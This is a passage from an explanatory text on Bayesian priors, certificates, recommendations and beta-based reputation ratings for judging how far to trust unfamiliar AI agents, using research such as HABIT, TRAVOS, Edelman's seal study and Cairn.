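These figures are less impressive than they look, because more than 91% of ratings on the site were "very helpful" or "most helpful", so an observer who expected every reviewer to be good would often have been close. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates from stereotypes alone fitted the true values poorly and were too high, because the observers had met few bad reviewers. They also simulated a more hostile site where 40% of reviewers were dishonest, but they designed it so that honest and dishonest reviewers mostly wrote about different categories.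 The simulation could therefore test whether the method finds a link between features and honesty, but not whether such a link exists among real agents.

The method also assumes that profiles are accurate and hard to forge. If legal specialists receive higher starting ratings, a bad agent can claim to be a legal specialist. Liu and colleagues expect the model to stop using features that are easy to fake, because those features will no longer distinguish good partners from bad. But the observer only finds out that a feature is unreliable after dealing with some of the fakes.

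A prior based on the features an agent shares with a group can be accurate for the group as a whole but put its cooperative members at a disadvantage. If one member in ten is cooperative, the prior is 0.1. With the running example's rates, a cooperative agent in that group needs eight cooperative acts in a row to reach 0.9, while an agent that starts at 0.5 needs four. If the observer won't deal with anyone below 0.5, the agent never gets to act, so the observer sees nothing that could correct its rating of the agent or its view of the group.

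This objection is a strong reason not to use a forecast alone to decide who gets a chance, even if the stereotype forecasts well. The law firm could give a low-rated agent a contract that is already public, so that an uncooperative agent would do little harm. Burnett and colleagues show how an agent can also use stereotypes to detect unwanted bias in the opinions it receives from others.

### Learning how much agents differ

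An average leaves out how much the members of a group vary. Suppose agents from two makers cooperate 70% of the time on average. The first maker's agents all cooperate close to 70% of the time, while most of the second maker's agents cooperate either almost always or almost never. An observer should start at 0.7 for a new agent from either maker, but a first refusal should lower that estimate much more if the agent comes from the second.

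The number of imaginary acts represents this difference. The observer could give the first maker's agents a prior equivalent to 100 imaginary acts, 70 of them cooperative, and the second maker's agents a prior equivalent to only one, counted as 0.7 cooperative and 0.3 uncooperative. One refusal then lowers the estimate from 0.7 to 0.69 for an agent from the first maker and to 0.35 for an agent from the second. The observer can learn such priors from data with a hierarchical model, which estimates each known agent's behaviour and, at a higher level, how behaviour varies across agents.

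*An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation*, by Teacy, Luck and colleagues, presents a hierarchical model called HABIT. Its lower level represents the observer's own experience and each outside source's opinions, and its upper level represents how these are related. HABIT can therefore learn even from a source that always reports the opposite of what happened, by reversing its reports. For an agent with no record, HABIT uses correlations among known agents with similar attributes, such as the organisation they belong to or the services they offer.

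Teacy and colleagues tested HABIT in simulations and on data from real web servers. They compared it with BLADE, an earlier Bayesian model that had outperformed several others. Measured by average error, HABIT was up to twice as accurate as BLADE at predicting how much an observer would gain from dealing with an agent. The comparison covered only behaviour that falls into separate categories, because BLADE can't handle any other kind.

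A hierarchical model can reduce the reference-class problem by giving less weight to a small group and more to the whole population. Nobody then has to choose outright between estimates such as 0.4 and 0.7, but someone still has to decide which attributes to include in the model.

### How long the prior matters

With enough evidence, observers who start with very different probabilities can end up agreeing. The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of this in 1962. If neither of two observers gives probability zero to any course of events the other considers possible, their forecasts of everything still to come will almost certainly converge as they watch the same events.

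Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied this idea to repeated games in 1993. In their model, each player chooses the best response to its beliefs and gives positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using. These players eventually predict each other's moves almost perfectly, and their play comes close to an equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. As with the two unforgiving types described earlier, they may never learn how the others would have responded to a move that nobody made.

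In the running example, two observers start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, so their odds always differ by a factor of nine, or 3.17 bits. A cooperative agent provides 0.53 bits per act on average, so the more sceptical observer needs about six more acts to reach the same odds. After 27 cooperative acts and 3 refusals, their odds are about 62,000 to 1 and 6,900 to 1 in favour of cooperation. Both probabilities are above 0.999, and the remaining disagreement has no practical importance.

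No evidence can change a prior of zero, because multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio leaves them at zero. An observer who gives cooperation a prior of zero will still be certain that the agent is uncooperative after a thousand cooperative acts, while an observer who starts at 0.001 will pass 0.5 after 12 in a row. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. The rule applies to every type on the list, including unlikely ones such as an agent that behaves well only while someone is watching.

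None of this helps much with a stranger the observer will meet once or twice. A firm that uses a supplier every day will soon see six acts, but many business relationships end before that.

### When the prior changes what happens

If an observer acts as well as watches, its prior can affect it long after it has identified the agent's type. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types*, showed this with HBA, the algorithm that weights a list of types by their posterior probabilities and uses those weights to plan its moves.

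The experiments used 78 games in which two players each choose between two actions and rank the four possible outcomes from 1 to 4. The players share a favourite outcome in 21 of the games. HBA had a list of ten possible types for the other player, made up of the true type and nine generated at random.

Albrecht and colleagues generated types in three ways. The first produced agents that aim for a particular sequence of joint moves, including some that punish any departure from it and some that never forgive one. The second produced decision trees, which always respond to the same history in the same way, and the third produced small neural networks, which can act at random. HBA played each game ten times, for 100 rounds each time, against an opponent of one of these types. It also played 10,000-round games against two kinds of opponent that try to learn HBA's behaviour, leaving out games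 in which those opponents would always choose the same action.

The study compared ten ways of calculating the prior:

| Prior | How it divides the probability |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Equally among all ten types |
| Random | Almost all of it among five types picked at random, with 0.0001 for each of the rest |
| Utility | More to types against which HBA could earn a high payoff |
| Stackelberg | More to types that would earn a high payoff themselves if HBA played its best response |
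| Welfare | More to types for which the sum of both payoffs would be high |
| Fairness | More to types for which the product of both payoffs would be high |
| Four optimised versions | So as to minimise the expected loss from planning against the wrong type, with the loss measured in each of the four ways above |

The Utility, Stackelberg, Welfare and Fairness priors raise the payoff measure to the tenth power, so they can be very lopsided. Under the Utility prior, a type that would let HBA earn 3 per round gets about 58 times the probability of a type that would let it earn 2.

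HBA often identified the true type within 3 to 5 rounds, but the prior still changed its long-run payoffs for every class of type, opponent and game, and many of the differences were statistically significant. Albrecht and colleagues explain that different priors can lead HBA to open with different moves. The other player responds to those moves, HBA responds in turn, and the games develop differently. For example, a pessimistic prior may lead HBA to refuse in the first round against an unforgiving opponent. HBA may learn in the third round that the opponent would have cooperated indefinitely, but by then the opponent has stopped cooperating.

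Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the prior's effect, because HBA could detect a poor opening and plan a way back to a better outcome. In other cases it increased the effect, because types that behave alike for the first few moves may differ later, so the prior is more likely to influence the first move when HBA looks further ahead.

The Utility prior consistently gave HBA higher payoffs than the uniform prior did. The Stackelberg prior consistently gave higher payoffs to the other player and raised total welfare and fairness. The random prior made no consistent difference, so concentrating probability on a few types was not enough to explain the gains. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that the gains come from optimism. HBA acts as if the other player is of a favourable type, which works as planned when the assumption is correct, and it soon adjusts if the player's behaviour shows otherwise.

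This is a good argument for giving strangers the benefit of the doubt when mistakes do little harm. In these games, a bad round lost HBA at most three points, and the other player's true type was always among those it considered. A law firm that hands a confidential file to the wrong agent can't undo the harm by adjusting later. The Utility prior also doesn't estimate how likely each type is, since the payoff HBA could earn against a type has no bearing on how common that type is. An observer can act on an optimistic prior in private, but if it uses one to calculate a rating for others, it will mislead them.

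### Strangers who may not be new

An agent with a new name may not be new. Suppose a market starts every newcomer at 0.5, and an agent cheats until its rating falls to 0.1. If it can register again for free, it can return to 0.5, so a rating below the starting value doesn't penalize the agent. Researchers call re-registering to escape a bad rating "whitewashing".

Whitewashing also lowers the base rate of cooperation among newcomers. Suppose a market has 900 cooperative agents, who each register once in a year, and 100 uncooperative agents, who each register ten times. Cooperative agents make up 90% of the market but only 900 of the year's 1,900 registrations, or 47%. An observer who starts each newcomer at 0.9 is using the cooperative share of agents when the relevant figure is the cooperative share of registrations.

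*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) models players who meet at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and can change their names whenever they like. Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to accept poor treatment from established players until they have built up a record. A player who cheats and takes a new name then has to go through this again. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can achieve substantially more cooperation than this one while players can change names freely.

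Honest newcomers face the same initial distrust as cheats who return under a new identity, although they have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to reduce this harm. A market could charge an entry fee, but that shuts out honest newcomers who can't afford it. Or a trusted body could issue each participant a single free identifier that nobody can replace. For a software agent, this might mean tying its record to the organisation responsible for it.

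Teacy and colleagues argue that it is unfair to treat every unknown agent as completely unreliable, and propose that the observer learn how reliable newcomers are in practice. In the example above, HABIT would settle near 0.47. That is the better forecast, but it may not be low enough to deter whitewashing. If hardly anyone is whitewashing yet, the learned rate will be high, and starting newcomers at a high rating makes whitewashing more attractive. A market that starts newcomers below their true rate is imposing a penalty, so anyone who reads its starting ratings as probabilities will underestimate how reliable newcomers are.

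### What language models assume about strangers

A language model acting as the observer has expectations of its own. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured these in 20 models with the Trust Game. In this game, one player sends part of $10 to another, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. The share of the tripled money returned measures the second player's trustworthiness, and the sender breaks even if that share is one third.

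To find each model's prior, Yan and colleagues showed it five past exchanges and asked what share the second player would return in a new one. They used the answer to generate five new exchanges at random, showed those to the model, and asked again, repeating this for 30 steps. Because the model sees only five exchanges at a time, its answers gradually depend less on the starting data and more on its own expectations. They ran 270 of these chains per model, from nine starting points. In theory, this procedure recovers the prior of a learner that draws its answers at random from its posterior. The models had to give a single best estimate instead, so the chains may show the right average but too little spread.

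In experiments with people, the average share returned is 0.372, so a sender who risks $10 gets back about $11.16. GPT-4.1's predictions were closest to the human distribution, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns than people actually make. The predictions from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two peaks, which could mean they covered two kinds of player. Because the prompts described a game between people, these results don't show what the models would predict about other software, and newer models may differ.

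Yan and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4.1's prior predicted how much GPT-4.1 itself would return. The typical prediction error was 0.119, slightly lower than the 0.127 for a prior based on human data. The error for the uniform prior was 0.161.

The average share that GPT-4.1 expected the sender to get back ranged from 0.298 to 0.447, depending on whether the sender was described as, for example, a doctor, an AI or a named public figure. That is the difference between a loss and a clear profit for the sender. The expected share was 0.18 for a sender described as neither warm nor competent, 0.20 for one described as only competent, 0.35 for only warm, and 0.45 for both. These numbers measure how well GPT-4.1 expected others to treat the sender, so they don't directly measure how far GPT-4.1 would trust that person. They do show that a short description can unintentionally act as a stereotype.

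Models can also treat strangers in ways that are hard to explain by beliefs alone. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games, with instructions to maximise their own points. In single games, the recent models almost always defected. When the same players met repeatedly, they achieved 59% of the possible gain from cooperation. When partners changed every round but each model could see its new partner's recent moves, the figure fell to 32%. It fell to 23% when the models could also see the histories of the partner's earlier partners.

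With changing partners, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, as one would expect. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. If their moves reflected how cooperative they thought the partner was, they judged a partner that had just cooperated to be less cooperative than one with no history.

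Other explanations are possible. Partners without a history appear at the start of the game, when a model may be trying to build a good record. A model trying to maximise its own points may also try to exploit a cooperative partner. Tewolde and colleagues leave open how to improve the models' use of reputation. For now, how a language model treats a stranger is a poor guide to what it believes about that stranger. A law firm that uses a language model as its observer would do better to set the prior and the likelihoods itself and let ordinary code apply the odds rule.

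## Using an institution's reputation or another party's word

An observer can also use what others say about a stranger. Suppose the contract-checking agent holds a certificate from a respected trade body. The law firm's program can treat the certificate like any other observation, by comparing how often cooperative and uncooperative agents hold one. If 80% of cooperative agents and 20% of uncooperative agents hold one, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A prior of 0.5 rises to 0.8, but a prior of 0.1 rises to only 0.31, because the odds go from 1:9 to 4:9. The certificate provides 2 bits of evidence, a little more than two cooperative acts provide in the running example.

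The lack of a certificate is also evidence. With these figures, it multiplies the odds of cooperation by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so a prior of 0.5 falls to 0.2. It matters much less when few agents of either type are certified. If 8% of cooperative agents and 2% of uncooperative agents hold a certificate, having one still multiplies the odds by 4, but lacking one multiplies them by 0.92/0.98, about 0.94.

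Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, uses Bayes' rule to show that a certificate should raise an observer's estimate only if trustworthy parties get it more often than untrustworthy ones do. Knowing that a certifier certifies 80% of cooperative agents is therefore not enough to interpret its certificate. If it also certifies 80% of uncooperative agents, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing from the certificate.

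The law firm could estimate the two rates from its own records. Suppose 21 of the 28 cooperative agents it has used were certified, and 4 of the 12 uncooperative ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.75/0.33 = 2.25, which raises the probability that a certified agent is cooperative from the firm's base rate of 0.7 to 0.84. But twelve uncooperative agents are too few for a precise figure. The ratio would have been 1.5 if two more of them had been certified, and 4.5 if two fewer had.

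### Two certificates from one audit

Suppose the agent also has an insurer's certificate, again with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the insurer and the trade body each carried out a separate audit, the observer can multiply the odds by 4 twice, which raises a prior of 0.5 to 16/17, or 0.94. If the insurer relied only on the trade body's audit, its certificate adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.8. An observer who starts at 0.1 and counts the same audit twice ends up at 0.64 instead of 0.31.

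A partly copied certificate adds some evidence, but less than an independent one. Suppose the insurer copies the trade body's decision half the time and otherwise does its own, equally good audit. Once the trade body has certified an agent, the insurer will certify it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if it is cooperative and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is not. The insurer's certificate therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5. Together, the two certificates multiply the odds by 6, which raises the probability that the agent is cooperative from 0.5 to 0.86.

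*A theoretical inter-organizational trust-based security model* (Hexmoor, Wilson and Bhattaram, 2006) describes two ways in which duplicates arise when agents share information. The same fact can reach an agent by two routes, or agents can produce the same fact from overlapping sources. The model gives each fact an identifier and tracks its route. If certificates carried an identifier for the audit behind them, an observer could recognise when two certificates rest on the same audit. The observer still wouldn't know if two separate audits had relied on the same documents from the agent's maker.

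A reputation can also be counted twice, once in the prior and once as evidence. If the law firm based its prior on how the maker's earlier agents behaved, the prior already reflects the maker's reputation, so the firm shouldn't also multiply the odds to account for it.

### Who applies for a badge

An agent that everyone already trusts gains little from a certificate, while one that strangers avoid may gain a lot. A certificate's likelihood ratio therefore depends on who applies as well as on who passes:

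$$\frac{P(\text{certified}\mid C)}{P(\text{certified}\mid U)} = \frac{P(\text{applies}\mid C)}{P(\text{applies}\mid U)} \times \frac{P(\text{passes}\mid \text{applies}, C)}{P(\text{passes}\mid \text{applies}, U)}$$

Suppose 30% of cooperative agents and 60% of uncooperative ones apply for a certificate, so applying has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If the test passes 90% of cooperative applicants and 40% of uncooperative ones, passing has a ratio of 2.25 among applicants, but the certificate's overall ratio is only 0.5 × 2.25, or 1.125. If the certifier passed everyone, the overall ratio would be 0.5, and holding a certificate would be evidence that an agent is uncooperative. Economists call this problem adverse selection.

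Edelman looked for adverse selection among websites. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine were certifiers whose privacy seals appeared on sign-up and checkout pages. To see how sites actually behaved, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested them automatically. Its programs gave each web form a single-use email address and counted the messages that followed. They also installed the software that sites offered and scanned for spyware. The comparison covered about half a million of the most visited sites. The likelihood ratios below follow from Edelman's counts:

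| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% | 0.45 |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% | 1.00 |
| With BBBOnLine seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.4 |
| Without BBBOnLine seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% | 1.00 |

A visitor who saw the TRUSTe seal should have become slightly more suspicious, because 94.6% of sites with the seal were trustworthy, compared with 97.5% of sites in general. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

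The evidence that BBBOnLine's seal was a good sign is weaker. If the seal were unrelated to conduct, we would expect about seven of its 287 sites to be untrustworthy, and the chance of finding three or fewer would be about 7%. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate of the seal's effect was negative, though not statistically significant.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was a monitoring tool, not an authority on privacy. It also said that two of the four bad sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme, and that a third was on its customer list because of a database error. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, acknowledges that the tests and the seals covered different things. A site could send users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But users seemed to treat the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and for that purpose it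 was misleading. An observer should check that a certificate covers the kind of cooperation they care about.

TRUSTe had little financial reason to be strict. The companies it certified paid up to $7,999 a year, and it earned nothing from those it turned away. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years and had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without requiring any member to change anything. But BBBOnLine also charged its members up to $7,000 a year, so fees alone can't explain the difference between the seals.

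BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. BBBOnLine's checks were slow, and it had issued only 631 certificates before it closed the programme to new applicants. Most of the strangers an observer meets may therefore lack a strict certificate.

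### A good name that has gone out of date

TRUSTe's early members may have deserved its good reputation. According to Edelman, none of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures cover all members, while the 5.4% figure covers only its most visited sites. Edelman had no records of how sites behaved in earlier years and judged them by their later conduct, so the trend could be misleading if many sites had changed.

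Edelman suggests that some users learn slowly and judge a seal by the sites that carried it in the past. In that case, the early sites make the seal valuable, and worse sites that join later can profit from it until users notice. A maker's reputation can mislead in the same way. A company's reputation for contract software that followed fixed rules is weak evidence about a new agent it has built on another supplier's language model.

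Even a certificate for a particular agent can go out of date, because the agent's maker can replace the model or instructions behind it and keep the name. Suppose a certificate has raised the observer's estimate from 0.5 to 0.8, and each update has a 25% chance of changing the agent so much that the estimate should return to 0.5. After one update the estimate should be 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725, and after three it should be about 0.63. The observer can only make this correction if it knows about the updates, so a certificate should name the version that the auditor tested.

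### Why an institution's word can still be worth having

An institution can have better evidence than the observer could collect alone. Suppose an auditor watches 30 acts by each applicant and certifies those that cooperate at least 22 times. With the running example's rates, 99.8% of cooperative agents would pass, and 0.8% of uncooperative ones. If every agent applies, the certificate has a likelihood ratio of about 124 and raises a prior of 0.1 to 0.93. The law firm would need to see nine cooperative acts in a row to learn as much, and each of those acts might put a client's contract at risk. The calculation assumes that agents behave the same way for an auditor as for a client.

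Pooling many parties' experience has similar advantages. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* that several observers can corroborate each other's reports. Some may have dealt with an agent that the party assessing it has never met, or dealt with it more recently.

Institutions may also have more to lose than an unknown agent. A certifier with a thousand clients risks the value of all their certificates if people discover that it approves anyone. But this risk deters a certifier only if bad certificates are discovered and have consequences for the certifier, and TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable for negligence and publishing the complaints they receive. An observer has more reason to trust a certifier that already faces such consequences.

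### Discounting a recommendation

Often the observer has only another party's word. For example, another law firm may recommend the contract-checking agent when the observer isn't sure how far to trust that firm. One family of methods divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Suppose the observer's opinion of the other firm as a source is 0.6 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.3 uncertainty, and the firm's opinion of the agent is 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty.

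Wang and colleagues use a "concatenation operator" that Wang and Singh had developed for this purpose. If the observer's belief in the source is $b_R$, and the source reports belief $b'$ and disbelief $d'$ in the agent, the observer's own opinion of the agent is

$$b = b_R b', \qquad d = b_R d', \qquad u = 1 - b_R b' - b_R d'$$

In the example, belief is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, disbelief is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and uncertainty is the remaining 0.46. If the observer splits the uncertainty evenly between the two outcomes, the estimated chance of cooperation falls from the other firm's 0.85 to 0.71. If the recommendation had passed through one more source that the observer trusts equally, belief would be 0.29, uncertainty would be 0.68, and the estimate would be 0.63.

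If the observer considers a source a complete liar, then $b_R = 0$, and the source's report leaves the observer entirely uncertain rather than convinced of the opposite. This is cautious, but it discards information when a source reliably says the opposite of what happened. The HABIT model described earlier can use that information. The operator also treats a source that the observer distrusts the same as one the observer knows nothing about, because only $b_R$ enters the formula.

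Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013), in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, object to this treatment of distrust in Audun Jøsang's discounting rule, which uses the same formula. They argue that if a source is completely certain of a claim, the observer should have the same belief, disbelief and uncertainty about the claim as about the source. In the example, that would give 0.6 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.3 uncertainty, while Jøsang's rule gives 0.6, 0 and 0.4. The better rule seems to depend on why the source is unreliable. A rival that lies gives the observer reason to believe the opposite of what it claims, whereas a sensor that fails at random gives no reason to believe the opposite of its reading.

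Combining several recommendations again risks counting the same evidence twice. Wang and colleagues add up evidence from different sources only when the reports reach the observer by routes that don't overlap. If two sources each leave the observer with the opinion above, Jøsang's formula for combining them reduces uncertainty from 0.46 to 0.30. Cerutti and colleagues would average the opinions of equally trusted sources, which leaves uncertainty at 0.46. Averaging is safer if both sources are repeating one audit, but it discards real corroboration if they aren't, and the observer can't tell from either formula which is the case.

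Cerutti and colleagues ran experiments comparing the observer's resulting opinions with the truth. Their operators estimated the expected probability about as well as Jøsang's, and significantly better in one case. On a measure that also accounts for uncertainty, their operators came closer to the truth than Jøsang's, with one exception.

### Scoring a source by its past accuracy

The discounting formulas need a figure for how far to trust each source. *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2005) presents TRAVOS, a trust model that calculates this figure from what happened after the source's earlier reports.

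Suppose the other law firm reports that the agent did nine jobs well and one badly. With a uniform prior, this implies a success rate of 10/12, or 0.83. TRAVOS divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals. With five of equal width, 0.83 falls in the interval from 0.8 to 1. TRAVOS then uses every past occasion when this source gave a report in that interval and the observer went on to deal with the agent described. If nine of ten such dealings went well, the probability that the true success rate after these reports lies between 0.8 and 1 is 0.68, and this is the source's accuracy score. If only three of the ten had gone well, the score would be about 0.0002. A source with no history gets 0.2, the width of the interval.

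TRAVOS uses the score to move the report towards the uniform prior. The reported rate of 0.83 falls to 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.33, or 0.73, and the spread of plausible rates widens in proportion. The observer then counts the report as about 3.7 good jobs and 0.8 bad ones. The same report from an unknown source would count as about 0.6 good jobs and 0.3 bad ones.

This adjustment also limits exaggeration. If the firm had claimed 900 good jobs and 100 bad ones, with the same accuracy score, the observer would count them as only about 12 and 3. Wang and colleagues want to penalise sources that inflate their evidence, but the scoring formula they chose doesn't reliably do so. If the observer has seen an agent succeed twice and fail once, a source that reports a thousand successes and a thousand failures gets a higher accuracy score (0.83) than one that reports five of each (0.78).

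Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS on 101 simulated service providers, whose success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The observer estimated each rate from the reports of 20 sources. Liars reversed the rates, so that 0.9 became 0.1. When half the sources lied, TRAVOS did better than guessing 0.5 for every provider, and it improved as the observer gained experience of the sources. When all of them lied, it did worse than the constant guess. An earlier method, which ignores reports that are far from the average, did worse still.

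Methods that trust the majority can fail badly with a stranger. Teacy and colleagues note that if nobody has dealt with the agent yet, only parties with a reason to lie will have anything to report. Even TRAVOS needs time to learn to discount these reports. When half the sources lied and the observer had only ten past interactions with each source, adding their reports to its own experience temporarily made its estimates worse. The effect disappeared with 20 interactions.

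Scoring sources by accuracy doesn't prevent shared evidence from being counted more than once. TRAVOS adds up the adjusted reports as if they were independent. If two firms with equally good records both describe the same ten jobs, the observer counts 7.4 good jobs and 1.6 bad ones when it should count 3.7 and 0.8. The observer can't detect this error from the firms' accuracy scores, because both firms are telling the truth.

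### Credentials and shared records for AI agents

AI agents already have some infrastructure for vouching, including the signed agent cards described earlier and public registries of thousands of servers that offer tools to agents. Chard and colleagues point out that registries and code signing verify software when its maker publishes it, so they don't show how it behaves afterwards. A signature is still useful because it lets an observer connect an agent to its record.

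Chard and colleagues have built a shared record of this kind, called Cairn. An agent can look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, and submit a rating from 0 to 1 afterwards. Everyone starts at 0.5 with zero confidence, and even the worst possible rating lowers a newcomer's score only to 0.458. Each rating's weight halves every three days, so a score of 0.82 from ten perfect ratings falls to 0.72 if three days pass without another. This decay is a reasonable precaution when makers can change their agents at any time, but it also discounts good evidence about agents that haven't changed.

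In simulations with honest and dishonest raters, Cairn identified 95% of the agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad, and a longer run identified the rest. It worked while most raters were honest. As the share of agents that gave every honest agent the lowest rating approached half, Cairn began to classify nearly all the honest agents as untrustworthy.

The simulations also showed that refusing to deal with low-rated agents made liars harder to identify. Chard and colleagues scored how well Cairn identified liars, with 1 meaning that it flagged every liar and nobody else. The score was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with higher ratings. It fell to 0.07 when they dealt only with partners rated above a fixed threshold, because the excluded agents generated no further evidence.

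Cairn's search function has a related weakness. On 894 tasks from its live records, the correct tool or data source appeared in the top five results 65% of the time, but when that tool or source had mostly negative reviews, the figure was 34%. The absence of a bad review from Cairn's search results is therefore not a sign of safety.

Chard and colleagues also tried the rating method on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. A language model rated about three comments by each of 5,000 active agents. Its ratings had almost no correlation with the platform's measures of popularity (0.03 for upvotes and 0.02 for karma). A second model's ratings of 3,306 of the comments had a correlation of 0.85 with the first model's. But two language models may share the same mistakes, and nobody checked their ratings against how the agents treated anyone. The low-rated agents mostly posted lazy or self-promoting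 comments, so the ratings are better evidence of how well the agents write than of whether they would cooperate.

In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose keeping a separate record for each type of work and grading each result by how thoroughly someone checked it. The system exists only as a design. They give the example of choosing an agent for a security audit of software that handles $10 million. One candidate has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only automated scanners checked its ten security tasks. The other has done 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and experts who reviewed the audits found 85% of them successful. A single overall score would probably favour the candidate with more tasks, while the proposed system would choose the one with expert-reviewed audits.

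The design also requires agents to put up collateral, which they can lose for poor work. A signed log shows who wrote each entry, but its operator can still delete entries, so the design stores proofs of the records on a blockchain. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how to measure a check's strength. Their scale only ranks checks from weaker to stronger. To turn a grade into a likelihood ratio, an observer would also need to know how often cooperative and uncooperative agents pass each kind of check. Collusion is another open problem, since an agent and its reviewer could agree on false approvals. Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning reviewers at random and having others check their work.

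*Intelligent AI Delegation*, also a design proposal, includes reputation and certifiable capabilities in its framework. It points out that a client needs less trust in an agent when it can easily check the result. The law firm could have a lawyer reread a sample of the checked contracts, so it needn't rely much on anyone's word about the quality of the work. The firm has no comparable way to check whether the agent kept copies, so it may have to depend on an auditor with access to the agent's systems.

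## Updating the rating on the agent's own conduct

Once the law firm starts sending contracts to the other company's agent, it gains evidence that doesn't rest on anyone else's word. The odds rule can turn this evidence into a rating, but only if the firm has a list of types and knows how often each one cooperates. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simpler method for online commerce that needs only two counts. If an agent has produced $r$ good outcomes and $s$ bad ones, its rating is

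$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

The method assumes that the agent has a fixed but unknown rate of good outcomes, $x$. The observer starts with the uniform prior, which is why the formula includes one extra good outcome and one extra bad one. After $r$ good and $s$ bad outcomes, the probability density of each rate is proportional to $x^r(1-x)^s$. This is a beta distribution, and the rating is its mean.

An agent that has checked nine contracts well and one badly gets a rating of 10/12, or 0.83, which is the forecast probability that it will check the next contract well. The probability that the agent is the running example's cooperative type is separate, and would be 0.98 after the same record if the firm had started at 0.5. An observer who used the two types would forecast a good outcome with probability 0.89. The beta rating is lower because it allows for every rate between 0 and 1. It therefore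 becomes accurate more slowly when the agent is one of the two types, but is safer to use when the agent is neither. After 70 cooperative acts and 30 refusals, the record that misled the two-type observer earlier, the beta rating is 71/102, or 0.70.

The formula gives good and bad outcomes the same weight. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (Lim, Kang and colleagues, 2021) describes trust as easy to lose but hard to gain, and a firm might want to count one leaked document as 20 bad outcomes. But the rating would then no longer forecast how often the agent does well. It would be better to keep the forecast accurate and consider the harm separately when deciding what to send.

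### How much evidence stands behind a rating

An agent with 1 good outcome out of 2 and an agent with 100 out of 200 both get a rating of 0.5, as they should, because in either case the next outcome is equally likely to be good or bad. But new evidence should change the first agent's rating more. One more good outcome raises it to 0.60, while the second agent's rises only to 0.502. The rating alone doesn't show this difference, so an observer needs a separate measure of certainty.

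Wang and Singh, in *Evidence-Based Trust*, base theirs on the shape of the beta distribution. Before any evidence arrives, every rate is equally likely and the density is flat at a height of 1. Evidence raises the density above 1 for some rates and lowers it for others. Certainty is the area that has moved above the flat line:

$$c(r,s) = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 |f(x) - 1|\,dx, \qquad f(x) = \frac{x^r(1-x)^s}{\int_0^1 y^r(1-y)^s\,dy}$$

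The factor of one half is there because the integral includes both the area above the line and the area missing below it, which are always equal.

A single bad outcome gives $f(x) = 2(1-x)$, a straight line that falls from 2 to 0. It is above 1 for rates below 0.5. The part above the flat line is a triangle with a base of 0.5 and a height of 1, so the certainty is 0.25. A single good outcome gives the mirror image and the same certainty. The formula gives these results for longer records:

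| Good outcomes | Rating | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| None seen yet | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 out of 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 1 out of 2 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 2 out of 2 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 5 out of 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 9 out of 10 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 100 out of 200 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

When half the outcomes are good, certainty rises from 0.19 after two outcomes to 0.82 after 200. With ten outcomes, certainty falls from 0.72 to 0.45 as the record becomes more mixed. A new outcome can also reduce certainty. After one good outcome, certainty is 0.25, and a bad outcome next lowers it to 0.19.

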